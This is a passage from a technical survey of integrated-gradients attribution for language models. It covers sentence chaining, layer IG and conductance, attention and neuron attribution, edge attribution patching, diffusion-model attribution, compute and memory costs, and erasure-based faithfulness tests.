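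Walker and Ewetz averaged token scores into sentence scores and compared CAGE with direct scores from five attribution methods, including IG with 20 steps. They tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The three datasets required the models to copy facts from a list, solve arithmetic word problems, and answer questions that combine several facts.

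For the arithmetic problems, they inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." among the real sentences and measured attribution coverage. A real sentence counts as covered if its share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an equal split among the real sentences. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Most of that came from methods that alter the text. The results for IG were mixed:

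| Model | IG, direct | IG with CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

A serious flaw in the coverage measure is that an explanation can score perfectly without distinguishing real sentences from distractors. In the paper's example, real sentences and distractors alternate. With four real sentences and three distractors, equal scores give each a share of 1/7, which lies between the limits of 1/8 and 3/8, so coverage is perfect. Chaining tends to spread scores more evenly, so it could improve coverage without identifying the right sentences.

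The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons, although some margins were tiny. For IG on the arithmetic problems, CAGE reduced the area under the curve (lower is better) from 0.257 to 0.229 with the smaller Llama and from 0.204 to 0.196 with the larger Qwen. If the measured probability covers the reasoning as well as the answer, the test favours CAGE, because CAGE scores include a sentence's effect on the reasoning and direct scores for the answer do not.

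Walker and Ewetz also tested CAGE without its constraints, on 100 questions. With Qwen 3 8B and scores from altering the text, dropping the rescaling worsened the area from 0.186 to 0.212. With scores that combine attention and IG, the area improved slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, although Walker and Ewetz state that relaxing the constraints consistently hurts. The rescaling therefore seems to matter less for gradient-based scores.

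None of these tests lets the model reason again after the prompt changes. To find out whether a prompt sentence affected the final answer through the reasoning, one can remove the sentence, have the model write several new solutions, and count how often the answer changes.

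## Attributing through hidden layers: layer integrated gradients and conductance

CAGE links tokens to each other but does not analyze the computation between them. IG can score units inside a model, such as neurons and attention weights, because it works at any point in a network where values can vary smoothly. Most IG software for text already relies on this property by treating the embedding layer as a hidden layer.

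### Why software starts at the embedding layer

IG needs points between the baseline and the input, which token IDs can't provide because they are discrete. In Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the Alibi library, the user therefore selects a layer and supplies token IDs for the text and the baseline. The software then interpolates between that layer's outputs for the two.

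Some models add other vectors to the word embedding. BERT adds one for the token's position and one for its segment, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts. GPT-2 adds only a position vector. LLaMA adds neither, and instead rotates vectors inside each attention layer by an angle that depends on the position. If the baseline keeps the same positions and segments, the added vectors cancel:

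(word + position + segment) − (baseline word + position + segment) = word − baseline word

IG on this sum therefore gives the same scores as IG on the word embeddings, and the position and segment get no score of their own. If the baseline replaces the whole sum with zeros, each score also includes the contribution of the position and segment.

Seldon's code selects the output of the whole embedding block, which in BERT and DistilBERT comes after a normalization layer. Normalization rescales each sum by a different amount, so the added vectors no longer cancel exactly. Two programs can therefore both apply IG "at the embedding layer" and return different scores.

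### Three scores for a hidden unit

Let hⱼ(x) be the activation (output value) of unit j in some layer, and let G be the rest of the network, so that F(x) = G(h(x)). Layer IG draws a straight line between the layer's activations for the baseline and for the input:

LayerIGⱼ = (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(b)) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ dα, with the gradient taken at h(b) + α(h(x) − h(b))

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keeps the straight line at the input. It uses the chain rule to measure how much of the IG attribution flows through unit j:

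Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα, with both derivatives taken at the input b + α(x − b)

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified this formula. Summing over the inputs gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path, so

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα

Conductance is IG along the curve that the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. It is computed by multiplying the gradient with respect to a unit's activation at each step by the change in that activation since the previous step, then summing over the steps.

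Internal influence comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. It averages the gradient at a unit over a chosen set of inputs. For inputs spread evenly along IG's path, this gives

Infⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ dα, with the gradient taken at h(b + α(x − b))

The formula doesn't multiply by the change in the unit, so it measures sensitivity and not contribution.

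A network with one input and two hidden units shows the difference. Let h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and G = h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both units and the output rise from 0 to 1.

| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Layer IG raises both units at the same rate, so halfway along its path they are at (0.5, 0.5). No input produces that pair, since x = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.25). Conductance follows the values the units actually take as x increases. Unit 2 rises mostly late on this curve, when unit 1 is already large and each increase in unit 2 has more effect. For text, the inputs that produce the curve are still IG's artificial mixtures of embeddings.

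Layer IG and conductance satisfy completeness only if every route from input to output goes through the chosen layer. In a Transformer, skip connections carry information around each attention and feed-forward module, so scores for the neurons inside one module don't add up to the full change in output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these scores with the effect of removing units one at a time. They used a convolutional sentiment network on 100 sentences, and an image network on 100 images. The average correlations were:

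| Score | Sentiment | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Internal influence had a negative correlation on the sentiment network because it leaves out factors that can reverse a score's sign. If a unit computes −x and the output equals the unit, then at x = 1 the output and the conductance are both −1, but internal influence is +1.

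Gradient times activation best predicted the effect of removing one unit at a time in both networks, though Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partly an artefact because such removal resembles taking a gradient. Conductance did better when they used the top-scored units to train small image classifiers. With five units, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation, and with 20 units it was 88% and 84%.

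Shrikumar and colleagues removed groups of neurons from a network that recognises handwritten digits. In its second layer, conductance predicted the change in output with an average error of 255.5, compared with 255.3 for a single gradient times the change from the baseline. Averaging over a path therefore does little to improve accuracy in some networks, perhaps because the layers above the chosen one are nearly linear.

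### Why a deep score no longer belongs to one token

At the embedding layer, the vector for "good" in "the movie was good" contains no information about the other words. The first attention block adds information from tokens on both sides in BERT, and only from earlier tokens in a generative model.

The last layer of a BERT classifier is the extreme case. The classifier uses only the final vector of the classification marker, so layer IG assigns the entire change in output to the marker and a score of 0 to every word. At the embedding layer, the same marker scores 0 if the baseline keeps it. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. A heatmap for a deep layer therefore shows where the model holds the information it uses, but printing the original words under the scores can mislead readers into thinking it shows which words supplied that information.

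Conductance can be traced back to the input tokens, because each term in its sum over i is the part of token i's IG score that flows through unit j. For example, an IG score of −0.6 for "not" might split into −0.5 through the vector at the position of "good" and −0.1 through the vector at its own position. This breakdown requires the original formula, since the simplified one gives only the total for each unit.

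### Attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied IG to the attention weights in BERT. Let A contain the weights of all the heads in one layer, and Aₕ those of head h. The scores are

Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ dα

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each entry scores one connection between two positions. The baseline is a layer in which no position attends to any other or to itself. The softmax can't produce such a layer, since its weights always add up to 1, and halfway along the path they add up to 1/2.

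With 20 steps, a 128-token text took about a second. In one example, the separator token received large attention weights but small attribution scores, so a heatmap of raw attention would have exaggerated its role.

To test the scores, Hao and colleagues rated each head by its highest attribution score, averaged over 200 examples, and removed the lowest-rated heads first. They compared this with rating heads by a single gradient times the attention weights. On MNLI, a three-way task like e-SNLI, keeping only 10% of the heads left accuracy at about 60% with attention attribution and about 40% with the single gradient. Guessing would give about 33%. Across all four datasets, they describe the two methods as competitive.

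They also used the highest-scoring word connections to build attack patterns. Adding one pattern to the first sentence of each MNLI pair lowered accuracy on the "entailment" class from 82.87% to 0.8%. This is good evidence that the model relied on these patterns, because the test changed the text itself.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used IG to look for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a mask, and scored the neurons in its feed-forward modules at the masked position. For a neuron with actual value w̄, the score is

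Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where P is the probability of the correct answer. If only this neuron moves, completeness makes the exact integral equal to P(w̄) − P(0), the fall in probability when the neuron is switched off. As with SIG, the integration would then only estimate something that a single extra run measures directly.

The published timing suggests the code did something else. BERT has 36,864 of these neurons, so scoring each separately with 20 steps and nine prompts would take 6.6 million gradients. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact, which is plausible only if the code changes all the neurons in a layer together. The scores would then divide the layer's joint effect among its neurons.

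For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. It then kept only those that appeared in a minimum share of the prompts for the same fact, and adjusted that share until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13. Because the procedure partly determined this number, it is weak evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

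Across 27,738 facts, setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The changes are relative, so a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone reduced the probability by only 1.5%. The selected neurons also differed between facts. Pairs of facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, and pairs with the same relation shared 1.23.

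These results establish that IG found influential neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that such neurons don't store knowledge. The researchers applied the same procedure to BERT and found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those", so grammatical number was as easy to localise as a fact. Editing such neurons shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer the model ranked highest. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward modules store patterns of token use, which often follow superficial cues such as how frequently words occur together.

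Redundancy is another problem. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where suppressing either one changes little, but suppressing both significantly lowers the probability. Scores computed by changing one neuron at a time would miss such pairs, just as occluding one word misses its effect when either of two words alone saturates the output.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) makes a stronger objection, based on 20 prompts and one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons route information and that a high IG score indicates influence rather than storage.

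The meaning of the 8-point rise depends on how the neurons were ranked. If the ranking used signed scores, the top neurons should have been those that supported the answer, so the rise would be a failure of IG itself. If it used absolute size, the top neurons could have had negative scores, and the rise would be what IG predicted. Removing influential neurons from generative models doesn't always cause a rise. With a different scoring method, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) found ten neurons per sentence whose removal lowered the average probability of the correct word from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B.

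IG is still used to score neurons. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula with the answer's total log-probability as the target. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends using these scores to narrow down a large set of candidates before testing them directly. It warns that later layers can offset a neuron's apparent effect.

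### Edge attribution patching

Other researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that can perform a task almost as well as the whole. A circuit consists of attention heads and feed-forward modules, connected by edges that carry one component's output to another. Activation patching tests an edge by running the model on a normal prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with the edge's activation replaced by its value for a corrupted prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing them all is slow.

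Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from one gradient. For an edge from component u to component v, with activation z_u on the normal prompt and z′_u on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the loss L is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂z_v

where z_v is the input to v. This is the estimate for a word swap from earlier, applied inside the network, and it fails in the same way when the gradient at the normal prompt is near zero.

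Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over points between the two prompts' embeddings, using five steps. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along the input path, as internal influence does, and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's activation. Despite its name, it is neither layer IG nor conductance. In the two-unit example, where both units change by 1, it gives 1/3 and 1/2, so completeness does not hold. Hanna and colleagues also tested a variant that interpolates the components' outputs, as layer IG does. It performed similarly but needed more computation.

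*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses EAP-IG to choose where to edit a model's knowledge, defines plain EAP as activation times gradient. This formula omits the corrupted activation, so it compares the edge with zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They corrupted every edge outside each circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no better than on the corrupted prompts.

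| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right name ("Mary" or "John") | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6; activation patching exceeded 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both exceeded 0.8 but trailed activation patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Choosing a later year | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Naming a capital's country | EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
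| Subject–verb agreement | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Naming a category ("gems" for "diamonds") | EAP-IG led by a wide margin |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward module, which the circuit needs to work. All the other methods gave that edge a high score.

Averaging did not consistently bring the estimates closer to the true patching effects. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with those effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking agreed more closely with activation patching only among roughly the top 50 edges, but a circuit depends mainly on those because most edges have little effect.

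A high score can also be misleading. On the category task, a version of EAP-IG that used KL divergence recovered all of the model's performance with 2,000 edges, and neither circuit based on real patching recovered nearly as much. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit left out components that normally reduce performance, which would let it perform well while misrepresenting how the model works.

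### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills it in over many denoising steps, so the evidence for a word can build up across steps as well as across layers. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) extends layer IG to this setting with Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG).

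At denoising step t, the target F_t is the total log-probability of the answer tokens the model has filled in so far, or of a fixed answer the user supplies. DLIG runs the model on the partly finished answer twice, once with the prompt and once with the prompt masked. It then applies layer IG between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. Repeating this over layers and steps gives a grid of scores for each token.

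For any one layer and step, DLIG is ordinary IG on the part of the network above that layer, so it inherits completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. Linearity lets users subtract the scores for two possible answers. Implementation invariance covers only the upper part of the network, so two models with identical outputs but different hidden layers can get different DLIG scores.

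Aswal and Hudelot take each prompt token's score from its own position, and interpret a positive score as the token pushing the model towards its answer. This is unreliable in deeper layers, where each position also contains information from other positions. Some of the prompt's effect has also moved to the answer's positions by then, so the prompt positions alone don't account for the whole change in F_t.

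The three case studies use DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, and 64 denoising steps:

- **Word senses.** The model had to say whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It was right on 91% of the "yes" cases and 36% of the "no" cases. Aswal and Hudelot asked whether the two answers drew on the prompt at different depths, but the average depth was layer 7.02 for "yes" and 7.01 for "no".
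- **Chains of facts.** The prompt contained a chain of facts leading to the right answer, mixed with distractors. The share of positive scores on the right chain was 0.150 above chance when the model succeeded and 0.138 above chance when it failed. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that errors don't come from attribution shifting to the distractors.
- **Missing sentences.** The model filled in the third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. The correlation between the size of the context's scores and the quality of the sentence was near zero early on and grew in later steps.

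The second result is based on fewer than 70 failures, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The third result is fragile. When Aswal and Hudelot split the stories into better and worse halves by quality, the size of the context's scores didn't differ significantly at any step. When they explained the original sentence instead of the model's own, the correlation was about 0.2 from the first step onwards. They attribute that correlation to the choice of target rather than to how the model used the context.

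Numerical accuracy is another open question. With 1,000 integration points, the completeness error was below 1% for all 72 tested combinations of layer and step, but the case studies used 12 points. The paper states that the error was also acceptable with 12 points, but its detailed completeness checks cover only 200 to 1,000.

Aswal and Hudelot present DLIG as a first check that takes little compute, and its results as hypotheses to confirm by intervention. For the chains of facts, one could mask a single fact, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes.

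## The computing cost on models with billions of parameters

Each point on an integration path requires one forward and one backward pass through the model. The 1,000 points in Aswal and Hudelot's accuracy check therefore require more than 80 times as much computation as the 12 points in their case studies. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a common size for open models, an explanation can take a fraction of a second or several hours, depending on the method.

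### Counting operations

A model with P parameters needs about 2P operations to process one token, because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. A backward pass to the inputs sends the gradient through the same weights in the opposite direction, which takes another 2P, so one gradient takes about 4P operations per token. Computing gradients for the weights adds a further 2P. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of how training data influences models, uses the resulting total of 6P per token in its estimates. Attribution doesn't need the weight gradients, so switching them off saves the last 2P.

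For a model with 8 billion parameters and a 1,000-token prompt, a forward pass takes 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, and computing a gradient takes twice as many. The times below are based on a speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is plausible for one data-centre graphics card (GPU).

| Calculation | Passes | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 0.3 seconds |
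| 50-step IG | 50 of each | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 seconds |
| Occlusion of every token | 1,000 forward | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 minutes |
| 50-step IG for each of 200 output tokens | 10,000 of each | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 53 minutes |
| 50-step SIG for one target | 50,000 of each | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 hours |

These figures leave out the computation needed to compare every token with every other token in the attention layers, which grows with the square of the text's length. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per embedding, this adds about 3% at 1,000 tokens. At about 30,000 tokens, it takes as much computation as all the calculations with the weights.

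Occlusion needs only forward passes, so it takes less compute than IG with m steps if the prompt has fewer than 2m tokens. The threshold is 100 tokens for 50-step IG and 1,000 tokens for 500-step IG. Occlusion also suits long answers, because one run with a masked token gives the new log-probability of every token in a fixed answer, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. Masking each prompt token in turn covers all 200 output tokens in about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, 6% of the number needed to run IG for each output token. In a decoder-only model, masking a token doesn't change the internal vectors of earlier tokens, and reusing those vectors saves about another 40%.

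SIG is the hardest method to justify computationally. With exact integrals, it ranks tokens in the same order as occlusion, but with 50 steps it needs 100 times as many operations.

### What has to fit in memory

At two bytes (16 bits) per weight, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB of memory, and their gradients would take up another 16 GB. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) measured memory use on models including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and found that methods based on weight gradients needed substantially more memory than methods that work on activations.

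The backward pass also needs many intermediate results from the forward pass. Suppose the model keeps 65,000 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, a realistic figure for a model of this size. At two bytes each, that is 4.2 MB per token, or 4.2 GB for a 1,000-token prompt.

IG's points lie on a known line, so software can process several in one batch. Batching lets the GPU do more operations at once but doesn't reduce their number. Each point needs its own 4.2 GB, so a batch of 50 would need about 210 GB, and a 24 GB card that already holds the weights has room for one point. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports similar limits when using a variant of IG to find which words make a medical question-answering model uncertain. With prompts of up to 512 tokens, the researchers processed eight points at a time on the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and two at a time on LLaMA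 2-7B.

Checkpointing saves memory by keeping only the vectors that enter each layer and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. In the example, this cuts the 4.2 GB to about 0.4 GB. The recomputation amounts to a second forward pass, so each gradient takes 50% more operations.

Reduced precision saves memory but can damage the scores. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504, and BF16, which has a far wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits. In one calculation on LLaMA 2, Achara and colleagues got infinite or undefined values in FP16 and finite ones in BF16. But BF16 can be too coarse for small steps. With 500 steps from a zero baseline, consecutive points near the end of the path differ by only 0.2%, and neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8%. Some of these points therefore round to the same embedding,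 which limits the benefit of extra steps.

Storing the weights in 4 bits shrinks them from 16 GB to 4 GB. Gradients can still reach the inputs because the software converts the weights back to a higher-precision format before multiplying. However, the scores apply to the compressed model, whose outputs can differ from the original's. Some fast code for compressed models also supports only forward passes.

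Users can also spread a model's layers over several GPUs. The forward pass then runs on one GPU after another, and the backward pass runs through them in reverse order, so most of the GPUs are idle at any moment unless several batches are in progress.

Methods that use second derivatives, such as Integrated Hessians and HETA, generally can't use fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which avoids storing the full table of attention weights but usually supports only first derivatives. They need plainer code that stores the tables. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, these tables take 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and about 205 GB for 10,000.

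### How many steps are enough

Papers and toolkits commonly use 20 to 50 steps. Captum defaults to 50. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for steering language models, also uses 50, and Liu and colleagues used 20.

These numbers look low for large models. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the convergence delta changed little beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen, it fell more slowly and less steadily, so they chose 1,000 steps. They used the end-of-text token as the baseline, and a different baseline could need more or fewer steps.

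The extra accuracy made little difference when the scores were used to improve the models' explanations. Each model answered a question, explained its answer, and then revised the explanation after seeing the five highest-scored words in the question. An explanation counted as unfaithful if it failed to mention an inserted word that had changed the answer. Feedback from IG lowered the share of unfaithful explanations from 54.8% to 36.3%, compared with 36.0% for feedback from attention weights and 37.2% for asking the model to rank the words. The main experiments covered 22,815 cases, so at the chosen step counts IG required a total of about 14 million gradients for each answer token. Asking the model to rank the words takes one extra response per case.

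Rankings seem to need fewer steps than scores that must add up. On the RoBERTa-based agency model BERTAgent, Aghababaei and colleagues found almost identical comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every setting from 50 to 1,000 steps, although the approximation error kept falling until about 300. Using very few steps can still make rankings worse. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses word scores to detect news texts that an attacker has altered to fool a RoBERTa classifier. Going from 10 to 100 IG steps raised the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.803 to 0.839, with most of the gain between 25 and 50 steps.

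### Reading the convergence delta

A convergence delta means little until it is divided by the total that the scores should add up to. If the log-probability of an answer rises from −9 at the baseline to −1 at the input, the scores should add up to 8, so a delta of 0.4 is a 5% error. If it rises only from −1.5 to −1, the total is 0.5 and the same delta is an 80% error.

A smaller delta doesn't guarantee better test results. When Enguehard increased IG from 50 to 250 steps with BERT on SST-2, the delta fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but log-odds improved only from −0.981 to −0.999, and sufficiency worsened slightly, from 0.352 to 0.355. These tests depend only on which tokens rank highest, and those tokens had probably stopped changing by 50 steps. Completeness over the whole text doesn't apply to SIG, so the delta of 4.82 that Enguehard lists for it isn't a numerical error.

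Achara and colleagues found the same gap between rankings and values on four test prompts with SmolLM3. They repeated each calculation with different numbers of samples, and the median correlation between the token rankings was at least 0.98 for all three kinds of baseline. Yet the scores missed their required totals by a median of 0.014 to 0.643, on an output that ranges from 0 to 1, and the zero baseline had the largest error. SmolLM3 uses RMSNorm, so this fits the earlier derivation, in which nearly all of the change happens very close to the zero vector. In that case, agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of accuracy, because all of them can miss the same short stretch of the path.

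Token scores can be wrong even when the delta is tiny. If the true scores of two tokens are 0.5 and 0.3 and the computed ones are 0.7 and 0.1, both pairs add up to 0.8 and the delta is 0.

The delta also can't show whether the software has changed the baseline. In one test, Achara and colleagues explained a prompt that contained a medical test result, using the same prompt without the result as the baseline. Adding the result lowered the model's uncertainty about its answer by 0.479. But the two prompts had to have the same number of tokens, and after alignment and padding, the uncertainty rose by 0.003 from baseline to prompt. The IG scores added up to this rise with an error of only about 0.00001, even though it was the wrong difference to explain. Running the model on the baseline before and after alignment exposes the mistake without computing any gradients.

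### Measured running times

Running times follow the operation counts only roughly. By operation count, the forward and backward passes should take equal time, but in the example Liu and colleagues timed, the backward pass took 40% as long as the forward pass. The number of IG steps is a better predictor of running time. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which scores a network's hidden units, timed Gemma-3n (5.44 billion parameters) on several older GPUs and found that ten-step IG took about 11 times as long as a single gradient.

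| Reported by | Model and text | Method | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* | RoBERTa, news | IG, 10 steps | 0.043 seconds |
| | | IG, 100 steps | 0.296 seconds |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | BERTAgent, very short tweets | IG, 300 steps | 0.45 seconds |
| | | SIG, 300 steps | 4.66 seconds |
| *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* | Gemma-3n, 128 tokens | One gradient | 0.72 seconds |
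| | | IG, 10 steps | 8 seconds |

SIG is much slower on longer texts. On one Tesla T4, a modest data-centre GPU, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. For 2,000 IMDB reviews, SIG took about five days with BERT or RoBERTa and two days with DistilBERT. Five days is 3.6 minutes per review for a model with about 110 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model, about 73 times as large, would take more than four hours per review on the same GPU.

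Methods that adapt their path to the model can be slow even on small networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, timed several path methods on an image classifier. IG took 1.6 milliseconds per step, while Guided IG, which steers its path away from large gradients, took 31.7. Guided IG uses the gradient at each point to choose the next, so it can't process the points in a batch. Adaptive paths can also take more steps. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), another image study, one adaptive method averaged 2,040 steps, while the other methods used 200.

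DIG's path also bends, but DIG avoids this bottleneck. Its points come from the embedding table alone, so software can build the whole path before running the model and then process the points in batches. Guided IG's speed disadvantage against IG should shrink on a model so large that only one point fits in memory, because IG can't use batches there either.

### Ways to save and what they give up

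Better spacing of the steps can make the scores more accurate with almost no extra computation. Suppose the output at position α on the path is α³, so the slope is 3α² and the scores should add up to 1. Five steps at the right-hand ends of five equal intervals, as in the IG sum given earlier, produce 1.32, while five steps at the midpoints produce 0.99. Captum's default, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, uses positions and weights that make the result exact for simple polynomials, and here it gives 1 with only two points. None of these rules works well if the output jumps within a very short stretch of the path. In that case, one can first use forward passes, which take half the computation of gradients, to find where the output changes, and then concentrate the steps there.

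Using fewer steps reduces computing time proportionally, but the scores may no longer be usable as shares of the output. Using too few also makes the token ranking worse. In Aghababaei and colleagues' comparison, GradientSHAP, which evaluates gradients at randomly sampled points between the input and its baselines, took a tenth of IG's time. GradientSHAP and the equally fast DeepLIFT were consistently the two worst methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

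Grouping tokens reduces the computation for SIG and occlusion, which depends on the number of units they score. If the 1,000-token prompt has 40 sentences, masking each sentence takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than half as many as 50-step IG. Masking the individual tokens of the three most important sentences then takes about 75 more runs. This shortcut can miss an important word if other words in its sentence cancel its effect or if another sentence duplicates it. Grouping doesn't speed up IG, because each backward pass already covers every token.

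IG can share its forward passes across several output tokens. One forward pass at each point of the path gives the log-probabilities of all 200 tokens, and the software then runs a backward pass for each token. This reduces the computation from 3.2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the software must keep the activations in memory until the last backward pass. Adding the log-probabilities before the backward pass reduces the computation to that of a single IG run, 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, but loses the separate scores for each output token. Fisher Scope has a similar trade-off, since using 256 directions instead of one requires 256 backward passes.

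Another option is to train a second network to produce the explanations, as DiffMask does when it learns which tokens to replace. After training, each explanation takes little more than a forward pass. But if the network is trained on 50-step IG scores for 10,000 texts, computing those scores takes 500,000 gradients, so this approach saves computation only when there are more than 10,000 further texts to explain. The learned scores needn't satisfy completeness, and they can be wrong on unfamiliar texts without any warning.

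A single gradient takes the least compute but doesn't satisfy completeness. In Liu and colleagues' erasure tests on six language models and two datasets, gradient times input beat 20-step IG in seven of the 12 combinations, tied in two and lost in three. These results are a good reason to try the single gradient first. But they don't rule out a benefit from averaging along a path, because 20 steps from a zero baseline may be far too few for models with RMSNorm.

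### Models without public weights

All gradient methods need the model's weights or a service that runs backward passes for the user. The API for a closed model normally returns only text and sometimes the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Users who can't compute gradients on a closed model can still use occlusion if its interface returns log-probabilities. Masking the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt one at a time means sending about a million tokens. This would cost 15 cents, plus a little for the output, at the price AxBench lists for GPT-4o mini in early 2025. Without log-probabilities, users would have to request many answers to each altered prompt and count how often the answer changes. Computing gradients on an open model instead is easier, but the scores explain the open model, which may rely on different words than the closed one.

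## How erasure tests measure faithfulness and where they mislead

IG with 50 steps is worth using over a single gradient only if its scores are more faithful, which researchers mostly judge with erasure tests. These tests are based on the idea that if the top-scored tokens matter to the model, removing them should change the output more than removing other tokens.

### The measures on a five-token review

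Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the top-scored tokens. As formulas, the two measures from DeYoung and colleagues are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

AOPC averages either measure over K cut-offs. For comprehensiveness, with rₖ as the top-scored tokens at cut-off k, it is

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)]

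Suppose a classifier gives "the movie was really good" a probability of 0.95, and an attribution method ranks the tokens "good", "really", "movie", "was", "the". With invented probabilities for the altered texts, the measures are:

| Tokens in r | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| and "really" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
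| and "movie" | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| and "was" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| all five | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

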